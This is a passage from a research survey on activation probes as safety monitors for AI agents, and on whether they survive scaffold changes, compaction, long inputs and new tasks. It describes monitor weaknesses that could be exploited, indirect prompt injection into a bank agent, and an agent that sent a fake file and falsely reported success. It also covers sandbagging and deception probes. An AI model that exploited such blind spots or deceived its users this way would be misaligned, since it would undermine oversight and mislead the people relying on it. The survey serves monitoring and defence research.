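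The score is an informative but crude safety monitor. Lu and colleagues had the models play a role in one turn and sent a harmful request in the next. The score in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, or 15% to 27% of the variation. Assistant-like scores rarely preceded harmful replies, but low scores preceded both harmful and harmless ones. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

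Lu and colleagues also used the axis to prevent drift, with a method they call *activation capping*:

h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest score allowed. If τ is 2 and an activation scores 0.5, the formula adds 1.5v to bring the score up to 2. Activations that score above 2 stay as they are. In the best settings for Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability tests. Capping also changes the activations that other monitors read at capped layers and all later ones, and a drift monitor at a capped layer can no longer record a score below τ.

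The conversations had no tools or system prompt, so they are weak evidence about coding agents. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from two agent scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex CLI. At various points in each session, they copied the preceding text, added an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model prefers, and had a language model rate how assistant-like the answer was from 0 to 3. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length.

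In one long session tested on 23 models, the average score changed by at least 0.30 points in 17 of them. Answers to factual questions hardly changed, much as general facts held up in Gemma's conversations. Across all 57 sessions, the drift was present at the first checkpoint and didn't grow. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect, so the kind of text seems to matter more than the particular history.

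Text from Claude Code caused about twice as much drift as text from Codex CLI in the same model. This is one of the few comparisons of two complete scaffolds, but different people used them for different tasks, and it measured behaviour rather than internal representations. The measured drift also depends heavily on the judge, averaging 0.17 points across the sessions with the main judge and −0.12 with another.

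In one experiment on this behaviour, Ding and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B's activations along the Assistant Axis until the score was back near its undrifted value, but the answers became no more assistant-like. Either the axis misses this kind of drift or steering at a single layer was too narrow an intervention. Lu and colleagues had to cap activations at several layers at once to get a useful effect.

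### Retrieved documents and tool results

Researchers have measured the effect of documents on activations more directly. *Task drift* occurs when text in a document or tool result diverts a model from what the user asked for. To detect it, *Get my drift?* (2024) records activations twice, once after the model has processed the user's task and again after it has processed the whole input, including the outside text. A classifier then uses the difference between the two:

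Δ = h(task and outside text) − h(task alone)

Subtracting one activation from the other has an advantage for agents because it removes any vector that the scaffold adds to both. But a real scaffold's effect may not be the same at both points, and the result also includes every change that a harmless document causes.

Those harmless changes can be large. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) studied *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software looks up documents and adds them to a question. Yeh and Li compared activations at the last input token, with and without a document, in Gemma-3-27B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B. A document on an unrelated subject changed the final-layer activations a lot, while one that helped answer the question changed them little.

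The large shifts accompanied a change in behaviour. An unrelated document made Gemma decline to answer trivia questions 98% of the time, even though it could answer them unaided. The version of Gemma without instruction training declined only 4% of the time and its activations hardly shifted, so the shift seems to reflect a trained tendency to decline when the documents don't help. A monitor that treated any large change as suspicious would raise an alarm whenever a search returned an irrelevant page.

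When one useful document accompanied three unrelated ones, the activations stayed close to those for the useful document alone. A developer therefore can't estimate the combined effect of several search results by measuring the shift from each one separately and adding them up.

The shift from useful documents is also small only in late layers. In the earlier layers of Llama 4 Scout, the representations of inputs with any document were far from those of inputs without one, and useful documents closed most of that gap only near the last layer. Many monitors, such as the probe of McKenzie and colleagues, read earlier layers. Yeh and Li also relied mainly on plots of the two directions with the most variation, and a probe may use a different direction.

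### Agent memories and compaction

An agent's memory works much like retrieval. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) explains that memories affect behaviour through text that the scaffold looks up and adds to the input, without changing the model's weights. Unlike in retrieval, the agent also writes to the memory store, so its memories change from run to run.

No published study appears to compare activations with and without an agent's retrieved memories. The results for documents suggest that an irrelevant memory would move activations more than a relevant one. If the bank's scaffold retrieved a note about a lost card instead of the one about Marta Klein, the monitor's score could change for a reason unrelated to fraud. A memory stored as an old transcript might have a stronger effect than a note, since replayed conversations flipped a probe and stories did not.

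Long-running agents also use *compaction*, which shortens the history when it approaches the model's input limit. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), the model usually summarizes its progress, and the scaffold starts a fresh input with that summary. Some scaffolds delete old tool results instead. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took runs in which an agent had completed its task, compacted the history partway through and had the agent continue from there. Accuracy was only 68.5% even with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, so compaction can remove information that the task still needs.

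No one seems to have measured how compaction affects activations either. *ContextEcho* found little change in behaviour across 169 compactions. Drift fell by 0.03 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.074 to a rise of 0.019. But average drift was only 0.17 points to begin with, so the data are compatible with compaction removing more than 40% of it.

The conversation results suggest that compaction may weaken a flip if the summary is written as an account of what happened, because it may then act more like a story, but may preserve the flip if the summary is written as an instruction to carry on in the same role. Replaying the same request after the full history and after its summary would help show which happens.

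Separately, compaction can lower a monitor's score by removing the text that raised it. Suppose the bank's monitor uses the maximum token score over the current input, and a tool result sets it off with a score of 5. Once a bland summary replaces that tool result, the maximum drops, although the payment is no safer. A monitor for long runs therefore has to store its earlier scores outside the model's input.

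### Who wrote the text

The bank's new scaffold puts memories in a different place. Chat formats label each message with its source, such as the system, the user, the assistant or a tool, so moving a memory can change its label.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put identical text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the activations. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. They describe the difference as a vector u that the model adds to the activations for text in its own role. Moving a memory from a user message to an assistant message therefore changes the score of a probe with weights w by about w·u.

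In Qwen3.8-27B, this difference was as large in the last third of a message as in the first, whereas the difference between user and system messages had halved by the last third. Seven of the 13 models could also identify which messages were their own. When Li and colleagues replaced the activations along eight directions per layer with those produced by the same text in a user message, the models stopped identifying their own messages as theirs but still answered questions about the content correctly. The text didn't have to come from the model, which fits the finding that replayed conversations affect a probe much as real ones do.

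How a model represents the source of a piece of text depends only partly on the text's label, such as "user" or "tool". Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to recognise the label from activations, using the same web text under each label so that writing style couldn't help. They then applied the probes to real conversations in four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they labelled users' messages as tool results, the probes still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool. In gpt-oss-20b, text that read like a model's reasoning scored about 85% as reasoning even with a user label.

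The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues kept the wording the same and changed only the label, while Ye and colleagues tested text whose label and style conflicted. Both cues affect the activations, but style usually has the larger effect when they conflict. A memory that quotes the customer's words may therefore look like a user message wherever the scaffold puts it, and the label may matter more for a neutral note.

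Ye and colleagues found that text looked less like a system message the later it came in the input, and that adding system labels didn't change this. So a scaffold that moves an identity document from before a long list of tools to after it may change the activations on the document, even if the document's words and label stay the same.

A mismatch between label and style might be a useful warning, for example when a tool result reads like an instruction from the user. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tested frozen role probes in a Qwen and a Gemma model, using harmless text in the same template for comparison so that the template alone couldn't distinguish the positive cases. The AUROCs in this exploratory test ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. If the scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width, the probes would catch 12% to 36% of positive cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

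## Do monitors built in one setting work in another?

Researchers could answer the bank's question directly by training a probe on runs in one scaffold, freezing it, and using it to score runs of the same model on the same tasks in a second scaffold. No published study appears to have done this. The closest experiments remove one tool, replace the system prompt, switch benchmarks or make the input much longer. Their results range from a small drop in performance to probes that score deceptive answers as less deceptive than honest ones.

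### The missing scaffold swap

Researchers do swap whole scaffolds when they study behaviour. *CoTrace* (2026) tested three versions of a model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. In mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold for coding agents, the version with extra supervised training fixed 24.7% of the bugs, ten percentage points less than the base model. In a scaffold developed together with the model, the same version fixed 35.0%, and runs that ended without a proposed fix fell from 155 to 64.

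So the experiment is feasible, but its result would be hard to interpret. A model that acts differently in a new scaffold makes different mistakes there, at a different rate. If a frozen probe's AUROC fell, the activations might have changed, or the new runs might contain cases that are harder to tell apart. Training a second probe in the new scaffold would help distinguish these explanations, because harder cases would lower its AUROC too.

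Studies of probes inside agents usually use only one scaffold. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) used only mini-swe-agent in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* and say that other scaffolds remain to be tested. The tests of the refusal direction kept the requests fixed and found a clear loss of AUROC, but they compared chat input with agent input and didn't compare different agent scaffolds.

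### One tool removed

The experiment closest to a scaffold change removed one of a coding agent's tools. In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, Sarfati trained probes to predict whether the agent's next action would change a file that existed before the run. The software around the agent labelled each action by comparing the files before and after the call, so the labels didn't depend on anyone's judgement.

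In Sarfati's first setup, the agent had a command line and a separate tool for editing files. A probe trained and tested in this setup had an AUROC of 0.9807, but it had mostly learned to recognise which tool the agent chose. The agent used the editing tool for 561 of its 579 overwrites, so knowing the next tool was enough to get an AUROC of 0.9590. Sarfati then removed the editing tool, which forced the agent to make every change through the command line.

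Removing the tool also removed that shortcut. Even so, the old probe reached 0.9401 on 350 calls from the second setup without retraining, compared with 0.9859 for a new probe. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the class averages were 2.2 standard deviations apart with the old probe and 3.1 with the new one, so the old probe kept about 70% of the new probe's separation.

The missing tool probably doesn't explain all of the difference. For the second test, Sarfati paired each overwrite with a harmless command of the same kind, for example a Python script that writes to an existing file with one that doesn't. The new probe had trained on pairs like these and used a different layer. The best comparison from the old probe's original setup is its AUROC of 0.9679 on command-line calls alone, but that figure comes from only 18 overwrites, and the harmless commands were not matched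 to them.

The result is encouraging for small changes to a scaffold. But the agent never broke an instruction to leave existing files alone, so it had permission for every overwrite in the data. We don't know whether either probe would give the same score to an overwrite the user had forbidden.

### New prompts, tools and attacks

Suppose an attacker adds a line to Marta Klein's email that tells the bank's agent to send the money elsewhere. This line is an *indirect prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in text that the agent retrieves. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the latest tool result contains one.

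The experiment combined the four environments of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, with four system prompts and six kinds of attack. The probes were trained on eight combinations. The strictest test covered 16 others in which the environment, system prompt and attack were all new. Across eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes' AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979, compared with averages of 0.46 to 0.59 for random directions.

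Training on several combinations helped only slightly. For GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters), a probe trained on one combination reached 0.944, compared with 0.949 for a probe trained on all eight. The number of examples had a clearer effect. With few examples, a probe for Qwen3-8B soon did well on its training data but lagged on the strict test, a sign that it had learned shortcuts. The gap narrowed as the training set grew. With the largest training set, the probe also reached 0.965 on two other prompt-injection benchmarks.

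These figures are slightly optimistic because Dong and colleagues report results from the layer that did best on the strict test, while a deployer has to pick a layer before seeing the new setting. They varied the system prompts, environments and attacks, but not the action loop or the format of tool calls within AgentDojo.

The probes' labels record whether an attack is present, not whether the agent obeys it. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite attacks until the agents obeyed them. The frozen probes, which read the agents' own activations, still detected these attacks, with AUROCs of 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B.

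Dong and colleagues also replayed other models' runs through Qwen3-8B, and its probe did about as well as the probes built for those models. Most of what the probes detect must therefore be available in the text. This may be why they transfer so well, since an instruction hidden in an email looks much the same whichever scaffold fetched the email.

### A different benchmark for tool calls

A probe can also appear to transfer well because of the composition of the new test. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict, before each step, whether an agent needed to call a tool. The probes used sparse-autoencoder features from GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, averaged over the last 32 tokens, and were trained on agent runs from Nvidia's Nemotron function-calling dataset. Tatsat and Shater then applied them, with the same weights and threshold, to the Berkeley Function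 Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which has different tools and task formats.

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe correct on Nemotron | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Nemotron steps that need a tool | 52% | 51% |
| Probe correct on BFCL | 87.7% | 77.7% |
| BFCL steps that need a tool | about 88% | about 88% |

On BFCL, which the probes were not trained on, always answering "yes" would be as accurate as the GPT-OSS probe and ten percentage points more accurate than the Gemma probe. The same rule would be right only about half the time on Nemotron, so the probes' higher accuracy on BFCL doesn't show that they work better there.

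Tatsat and Shater don't state the share of BFCL steps that need a tool, but it follows from the models' own behaviour. GPT-OSS skipped 10.8% of the calls it should have made, made a call on 56.3% of the steps that needed none, and was right 83.6% of the time overall. If p is the share of steps that need a tool, then

0.892p + 0.437(1 − p) = 0.836

which gives p ≈ 0.88. Gemma's figures give the same answer.

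The probe's 87.7% accuracy on BFCL doesn't show whether it failed. A probe that predicts a tool is needed at every step could get that score, but so could one that catches 86% of the steps that need a tool and never raises a false alarm. Tatsat and Shater don't report AUROC on BFCL or split the probe's errors by type, so we can't rule out either.

Their second probe, which sorts the next tool call into low, medium or high risk, did worse. Its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 46.6% in GPT-OSS and from 88.5% to 43.7% in Gemma. Some of the fall may come from the labels, because Tatsat and Shater had to assign BFCL's tools to risk levels by a rule of thumb. Most Nemotron calls are low-risk, so always answering "low" would have been right 89% of the time for GPT-OSS and 87% for Gemma.

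One BFCL episode suggests what went wrong. An agent placed a stock order, looked it up, canceled it, checked the account and opened a support ticket. The probe rated all five steps as high-risk, although only placing the order had that label. It may have responded more to the subject of trading than to the agent's next action.

### New tasks in the same scaffold

Other studies kept the scaffold and changed the tasks. Silva and colleagues collected 22,714 runs of two coding models in mini-swe-agent and trained probes to tell whether the program under repair currently passed its tests, or at least failed fewer of them than at the start. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.84 on new tasks from the benchmark used for training. It was between 0.63 and 0.78 when they transferred the probes without retraining between SWE-Bench-Verified, which contains only Python projects, and SWE-Bench-Pro, which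 adds other languages.

A third probe, for whether the program could be parsed, fell to near chance when transferred in either direction between the two benchmarks. More than 92% of the programs in SWE-Bench-Verified parse, compared with 52% to 57% in SWE-Bench-Pro. Even probes trained and tested on SWE-Bench-Verified had an AUROC below 0.60, so they had learned little that could transfer to SWE-Bench-Pro. A developer who sees a probe fail in a new setting should therefore first check that it worked in the original setting.

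*Goal-Drift Probes* reports more favourable results from linear probes trained to predict three steps ahead whether an agent's run would fail. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, run with ReAct in the household-chores game ALFWorld. The probes' AUROC was 0.989, and it averaged 0.99 on types of chore absent from the training data. It stayed at 0.939 or higher after the researchers removed everything in the activations that varied linearly with the step number, so the probes weren't just detecting how long a run had lasted.

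However, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on two new collections of runs with different random seeds, and 0.88 to 0.90 on a separate set of ALFWorld tasks. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a drop from 0.989 to 0.90 means the gap between the class averages shrank by 44%. None of these tests changed the scaffold, so if this probe's AUROC fell to 0.90 after a scaffold swap, the drop would be no larger than the one from collecting new runs. A swap experiment therefore needs fresh runs from the old scaffold as a baseline.

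Probes for deception in agents have been tested even less for transfer. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and put them under pressure, for example with a corrupted file or a message from a supposed authority. One agent had to forward a return label it couldn't open. It created a text file with the original name, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

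Zhang and colleagues replayed the runs through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on its activations, using a language model's judgements as labels. On runs by Gemini models, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, and a combined detector for false claims, concealment and evasive wording reached 0.943. But the training data came from the same benchmark and tool interface as these runs, supplemented with synthetic dialogues, so we can't infer from these results how well the probes would work in another scaffold.

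Replay also limits what such a probe can detect. GLM-4.7-Flash did not write the misleading reports, so its activations can reflect only what it infers from the transcript. That may be enough to catch a claim that contradicts an earlier tool result, but it can't reveal a plan that the acting model never wrote down. Of the 39 positive cases, 37 were false claims, so the test provides little evidence about whether the probes can detect omissions.

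### Much longer inputs

Every scaffold adds text, so testing monitors on longer inputs covers one part of a scaffold change. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs and also used short inputs to set the detection threshold. The long test inputs combined a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

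| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, peak of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest attention-weighted window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Best design from an automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
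| Attention-weighted, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging over the whole input almost completely hid the attacks, as the arithmetic of dilution predicts. Attention weighting still missed 88% of long attacks. (Kramár and colleagues describe its problem as too many alarms on long inputs. At the threshold used here, it raised none on the harmless ones and missed attacks instead.)

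*MultiMax* gives the probe several sets of weights, takes the highest token score from each, and adds those scores. It missed almost no long attacks, but it raised false alarms on 7.8% of harmless long inputs. For further tests, Kramár and colleagues chose a design that computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Averaging reduces the influence of a single stray token, and keeping only the highest average prevents a long stretch of harmless code from diluting the score.

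Training the attention probe on long inputs worked about as well, although it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. This shows that the activations still contained evidence of an attack, but the original probe had failed to pick it out.

Most agents' inputs are far shorter than these. The coding runs of Silva and colleagues had a median of 36,000 tokens, so the Gemini results overstate the effect of length alone in a typical scaffold. The Gemini tests also involved no tool specifications or action loop. A probe that handles long inputs can still fail in other ways. The chosen design missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such attacks, and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

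### Deception in other datasets

The largest losses occur with probes for deception in chat. Researchers often train these probes by having the model process the same factual statement under two system prompts, one telling it to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell which prompt preceded the statement.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard probe of this type on ten deception datasets with Gemma-2-9B. The probe's average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a dataset of games in which the model has to convince someone of a lie. It scored only 0.374 on questions that pressure the model to contradict facts it knows, so it tended to rank honest answers there as more deceptive than lies.

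Separate probes trained on each dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on held-out examples in nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers in almost every dataset, but in a form that the standard probe didn't match. Some of the new probes' performance may come from also learning cues specific to each dataset.

Natarajan and colleagues searched for a better probe by training 2,000 that differed in their prompt pair, set of facts, layer and rule for choosing tokens. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, and the set of facts 2.5%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

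The 70.6% figure refers to the prompts that created the training examples. It shows that the wording of the training contrast largely determines which direction the probe learns, much as Noël found for evaluation awareness. The prompts in the test data did not vary with the training prompts, so the figure does not measure how much a scaffold's system prompt disturbs a monitor.

Choosing that wording to suit the type of deception helped. On the dataset where the standard probe scored 0.374, a probe trained with prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797 by using the best of 16 such probes for each dataset, but they used the test results to choose them. A single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721.

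In a smaller experiment, probes transferred poorly between deception datasets. One researcher trained probes on each of three datasets in five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the average AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across datasets, the overall average was 0.468. In all five models, probes trained on role-play usually ranked examples of deliberate underperformance on tests as less deceptive than honest ones, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. The change in format from free-form dialogue to multiple-choice answers may be part of the reason.

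### What the probes had learned

A probe can learn to use anything that separates the classes in its training setting. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether probes could predict what a model was about to do. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the beginning of an unsafe response and applied probes to the last token before the model took over. The probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for the model's later behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always predicting the more common outcome.

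A probe can reach an AUROC of 0.80 without detecting anything about the model's next action. Suppose a test has equal numbers of runs about payments and about travel, and the model misbehaves in 80% of the payment runs and 20% of the travel runs. A probe that recognises only the subject gives every payment run the same high score and every travel run the same low score. If each bad run is paired with each good run, the bad run scores higher in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and ties in 32%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.80. Within either subject the AUROC is 0.5, so the probe can't distinguish bad runs from good ones if the next scaffold serves customers who ask only about payments.

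Fomin and colleagues' transfer results fit this account. When they trained a probe on one subject area and tested it on another, five of the six combinations gave no positive transfer. Their best probe may have learned more than the subject, but these results suggest that whatever else it learned was mostly specific to one area.

They also tested a direction that separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from its base version with an AUROC of 1.000. In 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response, the score never crossed the threshold. A score that tells two versions of a model apart may not predict what either will do, which was also a problem for the reward-hacking score in ReAct agents.

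Probes can also depend on text that reveals the behaviour they are meant to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sycophancy, bias and *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance. When the researchers filtered out text that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt that asked for it or reasoning that mentioned it, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38. They also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests.

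A monitor should sometimes rely on text, for example when a tool result contains an attacker's instruction. But a scaffold controls much of the text that these probes relied on. It supplies the system prompt, and it may ask for long reasoning, short reasoning or none. In Sarfati's second setup, the agent's reasoning was empty before about half of its tool calls. A probe that had learned to recognise talk of cheating in the reasoning would have no such text to respond to before those calls.

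Sarfati's probe did not depend on such text, since its AUROC was still 0.9783 on calls without written reasoning. It also flagged 24 of 40 edits that were labelled harmless because the agent had created the files, and most of its false alarms on held-out calls were attempted edits that failed. The probe seems to have learned something close to "about to edit an existing file", which is broader than the label but more likely to hold in another scaffold than a signal tied to one tool.

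### Which probes carry over

Other probes have generalised well beyond their training data. The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues did about as well as medium-sized language models on conversations unlike their training data, although the probes missed many cases when set to a low false-alarm rate. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* breaks misaligned behaviour into 18 indicators and trains probes for them on generated multi-turn conversations. On new benchmarks covering five kinds of misbehaviour, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 and matched a strong language-model judge. AgentDecept borrowed this method.

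Part of the difference comes from what the label refers to. Some labels, such as whether a tool result contains an injected instruction or whether a conversation has high stakes, depend mainly on the text in front of the model, so the evidence can look similar in two settings even if everything around it changes. A deception label depends on what the model knows and is trying to do, and the datasets define deception differently. In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson answered truthfully despite instructions to protect the company. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because it had learned to detect departures from the assigned role.

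Timing also matters for probes that predict actions. Sarfati's main probe scores the agent after it has committed to calling a tool but before it has written the command. A similar probe, trained one token before that point, had an AUROC of 0.9624 when applied one token earlier still, but only 0.7714 when applied 16 tokens earlier. Silva and colleagues could predict whether a program would pass its tests 25 steps later, but with AUROCs of about 0.55 and 0.65 on their two benchmarks, compared with 0.77 and 0.82 for the current program. Fomin and colleagues confirmed with a pair of nearly identical inputs that activations can't differ before the text does.

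Whether a monitor works in a new setting also depends on its training examples. The harmless examples need to share the scenario, tools and format of the harmful ones, or a probe can succeed by detecting those differences instead of the harm. Sarfati's second experiment did this by pairing similar commands. More varied data can also help, but Dong and colleagues got nearly the same result from one combination of prompt, environment and attack as from eight, so variety matters less when the signal is easy to find.

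These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in model, label, training data and test, so they are hypotheses more than findings. If they are right, a fraud monitor that has learned to recognise a sudden request to pay into a new account should lose less performance after the bank's change of software than one that has learned which tool usually comes before a fraudulent transfer. The bank can't tell which of the two it has from the monitor's AUROC under the old scaffold.

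## False alarms and missed cases at a fixed threshold

The bank's monitor can start to raise far too many alarms, or none, while its AUROC stays the same, because AUROC measures only how well the monitor ranks fraud above honest payments and doesn't depend on the threshold.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested activation monitors in four settings the way an operator would use them, choosing thresholds from one set of cases and then measuring false alarms and detections on another. No monitor met all of Gao's conditions for a working alarm, although activations clearly helped in two of the settings.

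### What counts as one alarm

Suppose the bank's monitor scores every step the agent takes and wrongly flags 5% of honest steps. The bank's staff review whole tasks, though, and a task goes to review if any of its steps raises an alarm. If the steps are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of p, the rate for a task with n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a false-alarm rate of p = 0.05 per step, and false alarms independent across steps, the monitor flags 23% of honest tasks with five steps, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. To flag only 5% of honest ten-step tasks, the bank would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. That requires a higher threshold, at which the monitor also catches less fraud.

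Steps in the same task share most of their input, so they are rarely independent. With a 5% false alarm rate per step, the rate per task after ten steps could be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks set off the alarm at every step, to 50%, if no task sets it off more than once. The bank therefore can't work out its rate per task from its rate per step. It has to measure the share of honest tasks whose highest score exceeds the threshold.

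Scaffolds can change how many honest tasks go to review because they affect the number of steps. If the new agent software splits the same work into twenty steps instead of ten, the share of honest tasks sent to review could rise from 40% to 64%, even if the scores of individual steps don't change.

### How many honest tasks a threshold needs

A threshold can look safe on a small sample by chance. Gao guards against this with a standard statistical method. In the simplest form of the method, the bank collects m honest tasks, records the highest score in each, and uses the highest of those m scores as the threshold.

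Let α be the false-alarm budget, the largest share of honest tasks that the bank is willing to flag, and let t be the score that exactly this share of honest tasks would exceed. The threshold is too low only if it lies below t, which requires all m tasks in the sample to score below t. The chance of that is (1 − α)^m. To keep it at or below a small number δ, the bank needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

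At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bank needs 59 honest tasks for a 5% budget (58.4 rounded up), 29 for a 10% budget and 299 for a 1% budget.

These are bare minimums. With only 59 tasks, one odd but honest payment can raise the threshold above the scores of most frauds. A larger sample lets the bank ignore a few of the highest scores. For a 5% budget, Gao's method sets the threshold at the second-highest score when there are 100 benign cases, which leaves 1% of the sample above it, and at the twelfth-highest when there are 372, which leaves 3% above it.

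The tasks also have to be independent, so twenty steps from one task count as one example. The guarantee covers only new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the sample. Tasks run in a new scaffold come from a different distribution, so the bank's guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Four tests of a locked threshold

The table shows Gao's results for monitors that use only activations. "Benign units" are the independent cases available for setting the threshold.

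| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Benign units | AUROC | False alarms / detections, 5% budget | False alarms / detections, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes chat | Whether the input has high stakes | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| Refusal | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | Whether the agent will obey an injected instruction | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
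| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

In the two chat settings, false-alarm rates stayed within budget, and activations added information that Gao's text-based monitors had missed. At the 5% budget, a simple text classifier caught 38% of high-stakes inputs, and adding activations raised this to 64%. For refusals, the combination raised detection from 61% to 72%. Neither setting reached Gao's project target of at least 80% detection at both budgets.

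The reasons for the missed cases differ. With only 69 benign inputs, the high-stakes threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget had to be set at the highest benign score, and the actual false-alarm rate was only 1%. A larger sample might have allowed a lower threshold and more detections. For refusals, even a 5% threshold without the statistical safety margin caught only 75% of them, so the main problem was that too many refusals scored no higher than the top few percent of benign requests.

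The refusal data also show that the monitor with the best AUROC can be the wrong choice. When Gao trained a monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This training method is not reliable, however. Gao tried it after seeing the test results, and at the 5% budget it reduced detection to 57.4%.

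Gao couldn't set a threshold for the ST-WebAgentBench tasks, which all used a customer-management program. The test runs contained 2,237 scored steps, but there were only 23 independent benign task templates for calibration, and guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes 29. With 23, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed at that confidence is about 12%. Without a threshold the monitor never raises an alarm, so Gao rightly doesn't count its 0% false-alarm rate as a success.

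### Missed attacks in AgentDojo

The AgentDojo test is closest to the bank's situation. A Qwen2.5-7B agent reads a tool result that contains an attacker's instruction, and the monitor has to predict, before the agent acts, whether it will carry out the instruction. This is harder than detecting whether an attack is present, which is all the probes by Dong and colleagues had to do.

Gao ran each case ten times with different random seeds and counted alarms by case. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt scored above the threshold, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did. Of the 82 usable test cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, including 31 that had both and count in both groups.

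One monitor averaged activations over the whole input and ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. With a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, and with a 10% budget it caught four. The threshold for the 5% budget was the second-highest score among the 100 benign calibration cases, so two or more of those cases must have scored at least as high as every unsafe attempt in the test.

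A bell-curve estimate would not have revealed this problem. If the scores of safe and unsafe attempts followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 would catch more than a quarter of unsafe attempts even at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per attempt. Detection rates calculated this way can be far too optimistic because they depend on the highest scores among safe attempts, where real data may look least like a bell curve.

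Gao's main monitor, which used only the last token, raised more false alarms than its calibration predicted. At the 10% setting, the calibration data put its false-alarm rate below 9% with 95% confidence, but it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would be only 0.17%. The two sets used the same model, scaffold and benchmark, but different user tasks. A change of tasks alone may therefore be enough to make a threshold unreliable, and a deployer who changes the scaffold at the same time may wrongly blame the scaffold.

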